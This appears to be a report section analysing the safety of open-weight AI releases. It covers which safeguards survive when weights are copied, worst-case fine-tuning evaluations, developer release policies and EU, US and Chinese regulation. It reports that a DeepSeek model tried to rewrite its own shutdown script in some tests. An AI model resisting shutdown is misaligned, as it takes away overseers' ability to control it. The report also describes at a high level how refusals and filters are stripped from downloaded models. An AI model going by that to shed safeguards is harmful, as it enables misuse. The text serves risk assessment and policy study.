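Attackers add to the problem by looking for requests that get through every layer at once. A developer who tests each filter on a fixed set of harmful prompts will miss these requests, because the test prompts weren't designed to beat the whole system.

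When someone downloads a model and runs their own copy, all the safeguards on the provider's server stop applying at once. The total number of safeguards therefore matters less for a downloaded model than the number built into its weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining controls on the data, the weights and the deployed system, since each has gaps that another can cover. In an open-weight release, the developer can apply the first two, but whoever runs the model decides whether to apply the third.

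### How the UK AI Security Institute rates the methods

The UK AI Security Institute assessed methods for managing the risks of open-weight models in 2025. It describes its ratings as the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team. Its written verdicts follow.

| Method | Where it acts | The Institute's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Model | One of the two most important methods, though filtering web-scale data is difficult |
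| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Model | Dozens of training examples can undo current methods in minutes |
| Tracing and marking models | Model | Useful, though people can get around it with some effort |
| Marking AI-generated content | Surrounding software | Removable, but valuable for studying how such content spreads |
| Monitoring and filters | Surrounding software | Helpful and well established, but trivial to disable |
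| Full-access audits | Procedure | One of the two most important methods, and should include tests with harmful fine-tuning |
| Documentation | Procedure | Helps researchers study the model and its effects |
| Staged release | Procedure | Lets the developer watch how people use the model before a full release |
| Identity checks | Procedure | Help the developer monitor use and grant access selectively |
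| Withdrawing or replacing a model | Procedure | Can't recall copies, but can slow their spread |
| Not releasing the weights of high-risk models | Procedure | A strong defence against many later risks |

The two measures the Institute favours work in different ways. Data curation changes what every copy of the model can do. An audit protects people only indirectly, by showing the developer how bad the worst case could be while there is still time to withhold the weights.

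The high rating for data curation relies partly on *Deep Ignorance*, the Institute's own joint study. Rosati and colleagues have since questioned that study's explanation of tamper resistance. It is less disputed that the alternatives are weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that external filters are trivial to disable and that even the best tamper-resistant unlearning fails under further fine-tuning.

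### What stays with a copy

The next table shows what happens to each component's safeguards when someone copies only the weights. The last column gives the harm that each safeguard can still reduce among people who use the copy.

| Component and safeguard | Travels with a copy? | Removable by the holder? | Harm still addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: filtering | Yes, as missing knowledge | Only by supplying the knowledge, through fine-tuning or in the prompt | Misuse that needs specialised knowledge the holder can't easily supply |
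| Weights: refusal training | Yes | Yes, with brief fine-tuning | Accidents and casual misuse |
| Weights: unlearning | Yes | Yes, with somewhat more fine-tuning | As above, plus misuse by people with little skill or data |
| Usage code: filters, prompts and watermarks | Only if the holder takes the code too | Yes, by deleting them or using other software | None, unless a deployer installs them again |
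| Separate guard model | Only if the holder downloads it | Yes, by not running it | None, unless a deployer adds one |
| Licence and use policy | Often lost, especially in derivatives | The holder can ignore it, at some legal risk | Misuse by people who know the terms and respect them |
| Hosted service: monitoring, limits and bans | No | Nothing to remove, since the copy never had them | None, unless a new host adds its own |

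The table covers only what a holder can do alone. People can also download a version that someone else has already altered to remove the refusals or restore the filtered knowledge.

The "none" entries depend on who runs the copy, since a careful deployer can add filters and account checks back. But if a fraudster downloads gpt-oss to write phishing emails, no row in the table offers much protection, because the task requires no hazardous knowledge and the requests may contain nothing that would trigger a refusal. The victim's email scanner still works because it is separate from the release.

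## How should a release be judged when its outer safeguards can be left behind?

Hosted chatbots are usually tested with their filters and account checks in place, and finished models with their refusals intact. People who download the weights don't get the filters or account checks and can train out the refusals, so both kinds of test can make a release look safer than it is. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what other people could modify the model to do, and how much that would add to what is already available to them.

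### Worst-case and marginal testing

Worst-case testing begins with the weights, without the service's filters, prompts or monitoring. The developer then attacks its own model as a hostile user might, by training out the refusals and trying to improve the model's dangerous abilities, and tests it again.

Let *R* be the released model's score on a test of some dangerous ability, *W* its score after the attack, and *B* the best score among models that people can already use. Then

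safety gap = *W* − *R*, and

marginal capability = *W* − *B*.

The safety gap is how much capability the model's own safeguards were suppressing. The marginal capability is how much the release adds to what is already available. A model can have a large safety gap but almost no marginal capability if an equally capable model is already public.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. They also cite evidence that the safety gap widens as models get larger. They describe simulated attacks as giving an upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights, but the reliability of that bound depends on the strength of the attack. Someone with better data or more patience might succeed where the developer's attack failed.

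### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far below a worrying level.

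OpenAI wanted to know whether any version would reach the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

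One biology test covers the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the attack it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this ability. However, the three other open models scored about the same once the testers got around their refusals, so on this test the safety gap was large and the marginal capability was close to zero.

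On the other biology tests, the attacked model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open models, both before and after the attack. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average across these the attacked model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

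The attack did little to improve the model's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misused tools or stopping too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

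OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish the model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method at OpenAI's request but did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues may have overstated what gpt-oss added, because they did not fine-tune the other open models, which could have made those models more capable too. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get more from gpt-oss than they did.

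The study also clarifies OpenAI's finding that data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology once both stopped refusing. Halving the material on a subject is much weaker than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result is poor evidence against thorough filtering.

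The conclusions about gpt-oss are also specific to 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Since then, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a restricted Anthropic model on three simulated networks. A developer today can't reuse OpenAI's result because both the models and the baseline have changed.

### The assessment of Inkling

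Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a similar judgement in 2026 about its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test.

The company first ran its own evaluations of the models' dangerous scientific and hacking knowledge, their ability to use that knowledge, and their responses to other harmful requests, including ones that involved using tools. It also tested harmful prompts alongside similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would seem perfectly safe. On all these tests, the Inkling models did about as well as other open-weight models.

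It then gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons-related and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Unlike OpenAI, it used open models as its main baseline. This comparison is more relevant to someone deciding what to download, but it makes the result depend on what other companies have already released.

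The company argues that showing a model isn't the most dangerous one available is "important but not sufficient". It therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility might make an existing danger easier to exploit. Test scores can fail to reflect such differences. Two models might score the same on a hacking test, but far more people can misuse one that runs on a laptop than one that needs a room full of processors.

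### DeepSeek's three tiers

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab were each deciding about particular models, whereas DeepSeek has published a standing policy. The 12-page document, released on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In it, DeepSeek commits to continuing to publish weights but sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the tiers in detail.

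| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails (with a phased release also considered), and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
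| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally |

A red line is an outcome that the developer treats as unacceptable, whatever other models can do. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each risk area, so a model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. An L3 rating in one area is enough to trigger the strictest condition. Separate tiers keep poor results in one area from hiding dangerous strength in another, which can happen in an overall ranking.

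DeepSeek also approves the hosted service and the download separately. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the service's guardrails. A model approved for the hosted service could therefore still be rejected for download.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would have missed most of this behaviour.

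For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that still work after release, which favours changes to the training data and the weights over filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability depends on methods that have so far rarely been both precise and durable.

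The policy also relies on licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the four areas of harm. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, so its separate terms may not bind people who download the weights. The same may be true of Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that the tiers depend on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. But DeepSeek requires a model's evaluators to be independent of those who manage its release, and each model card must summarise the test results and give the reasons for publishing.

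### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues also has three levels, but it sorts models by the risk that remains after mitigation, not by their rank among competitors.

In the *green zone*, the developer can publish the full weights. A model qualifies only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original and for altered copies, including ones that no longer refuse anything. In the *yellow zone*, the developer can use a staged release, access for vetted researchers, a gated download, or an API while it evaluates the weights. In the *red zone*, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

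To choose a zone, developers consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after an attack, and how well society could cope with the harm. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later, once software maintainers have fixed more flaws or companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders better. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer has fewer ways to control it after release.

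DeepSeek's tiers are easier to apply, since a developer can run the same tests on its own model and on others. But the tiers rank models against each other rather than measure danger, so if the leading closed models improve, a model that would have been L3 can become L2 without becoming any safer. The zones avoid this problem but require a broad judgement about society's defences, on which two honest developers could easily disagree. In the yellow zone, the framework also favours limiting access, whereas an L2 model that meets DeepSeek's conditions can be made fully downloadable without a period of limited access first.

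DeepSeek tests for loss of control in every model it plans to publish, but Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

### What should the baseline be?

The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already get an equivalent one. If nine better hacking models are already available, a developer who withholds a tenth denies it to researchers and small companies, while attackers can download one of the others. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

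They also point out its main weakness, which Wallace and colleagues raise about their own study: small increases add up. Suppose everyone agrees that a score of 60 on some test of dangerous ability would be unacceptable in a public model, and the best open model scores 40. Each new release scores 3 points more than the one before. After *n* releases, the best open model scores

40 + 3*n*,

which passes 60 at the seventh release. Each developer could truthfully say that it had added only 3 points. (The numbers are invented, and real progress is less regular.)

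DeepSeek's tiers have the same problem. When the company publishes an L2 model better than every open rival, that model becomes the new reference, and a slightly weaker one can qualify as L1 without committee approval. A careless release by another company has the same effect. Two developers about to publish similar models could each argue that the other's release makes its own harmless.

Releasing an open model can add risk even if it scores the same as a closed one, because people can then use its abilities without a host's supervision.

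A developer needs both marginal tests, which measure what one decision changes, and an absolute limit, which addresses how dangerous the public models have become. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review regularly whether the cumulative trend warrants a new threshold. DeepSeek's policy requires it to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each harm, and its red lines, unlike its tiers, don't change in response to competitors. It is hard to decide where such lines should be, and a developer may not keep to them when a rival has already published something similar.

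### The argument over broad release

In July 2026, companies argued publicly over whether governments should restrict open weights at all. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the best American ones, had led some US officials to consider action against such models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, argues for broad release. It compares open weights with open-source software, which developers around the world can study and improve, and which now supports most of the internet. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies also signed the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

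The comparison with open-source software holds for people who want safe systems. They can inspect a model, fix its weaknesses and run it without depending on one company, as Hugging Face did when it used an open model to investigate a break-in. The comparison is weaker for misuse because attackers have no reason to install a better safeguard, unlike software users, who benefit from installing the fixes volunteers write.

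Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that month that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, exempting less capable ones. He also supported tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that use a competitor's output on an industrial scale to train their own models.

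Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a release.

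Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from rules that slow its open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see greater scrutiny of open models as possible regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out rivals. Many of the letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft hosts the models. These interests are a reason to want independent testers, but they aren't evidence of whether defenders or attackers gain more.

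Even under Amodei's proposal, a test can show what a model could do after a particular attack, but not how many people will eventually misuse it. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who must supply the missing safeguards in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that sets duties for open-weight developers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. These rules apply to a "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

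Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers keep for regulators and pass to companies building on their models. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but can keep the training data private. The licence must let people access, use, modify and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. A qualifying developer still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training content.

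Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for this lighter treatment if it allows only research or non-commercial use, as the FLUX non-commercial licence does. A licence also doesn't qualify if it requires users above a certain size to get separate permission, as Llama's does for companies with very large numbers of users. GLM-5.3's security review for large hosting companies would probably cause the same problem. However, the guidelines accept narrow safety terms that restrict seriously dangerous uses, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. It is less clear whether the long lists of forbidden uses in RAIL licences would pass.

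None of this treatment applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Providers must notify the Commission, test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a written framework for managing systemic risk. The code's security commitment ends once the weights are public, because they can no longer be stolen.

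A person who modifies a model can also become a provider. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification, but someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than that. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion. Each token takes roughly the same computing power to process in both cases, so the attack used about 0.06% of the original total, around a six-hundredth of the threshold. Someone who trains the refusals out of a model and shares the result would therefore not usually become a provider under this test, even though the change could matter more for safety than a much larger one.

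Companies that build products on a model have separate duties for the whole system, even if someone else made the model. These are strictest for uses the Act calls high-risk, such as grading pupils or screening job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional use, so they don't require someone running a private copy at home to add a filter. For that copy, the law relies on what the developer did before release and on other laws that punish the harm itself.

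### Policy in the United States and China

US federal policy has mostly favoured open weights. In 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. But by July 2026 the administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through their outputs. Amodei wrote that the administration had also moved towards testing models before release. Tests of what a model can do would address a dangerous model from an American developer, which sanctions based on who made it would not.

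China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly cover services offered to the public in China, so they apply more directly to a hosted chatbot than to a file that someone downloads abroad. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, responds to the spread of open-source models and covers their possible use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The framework isn't binding, but it gives sector regulators a scheme for grading risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models but wasn't guaranteed to continue.

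DeepSeek's tiers are its own policy, and 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model it could profit from publishing.
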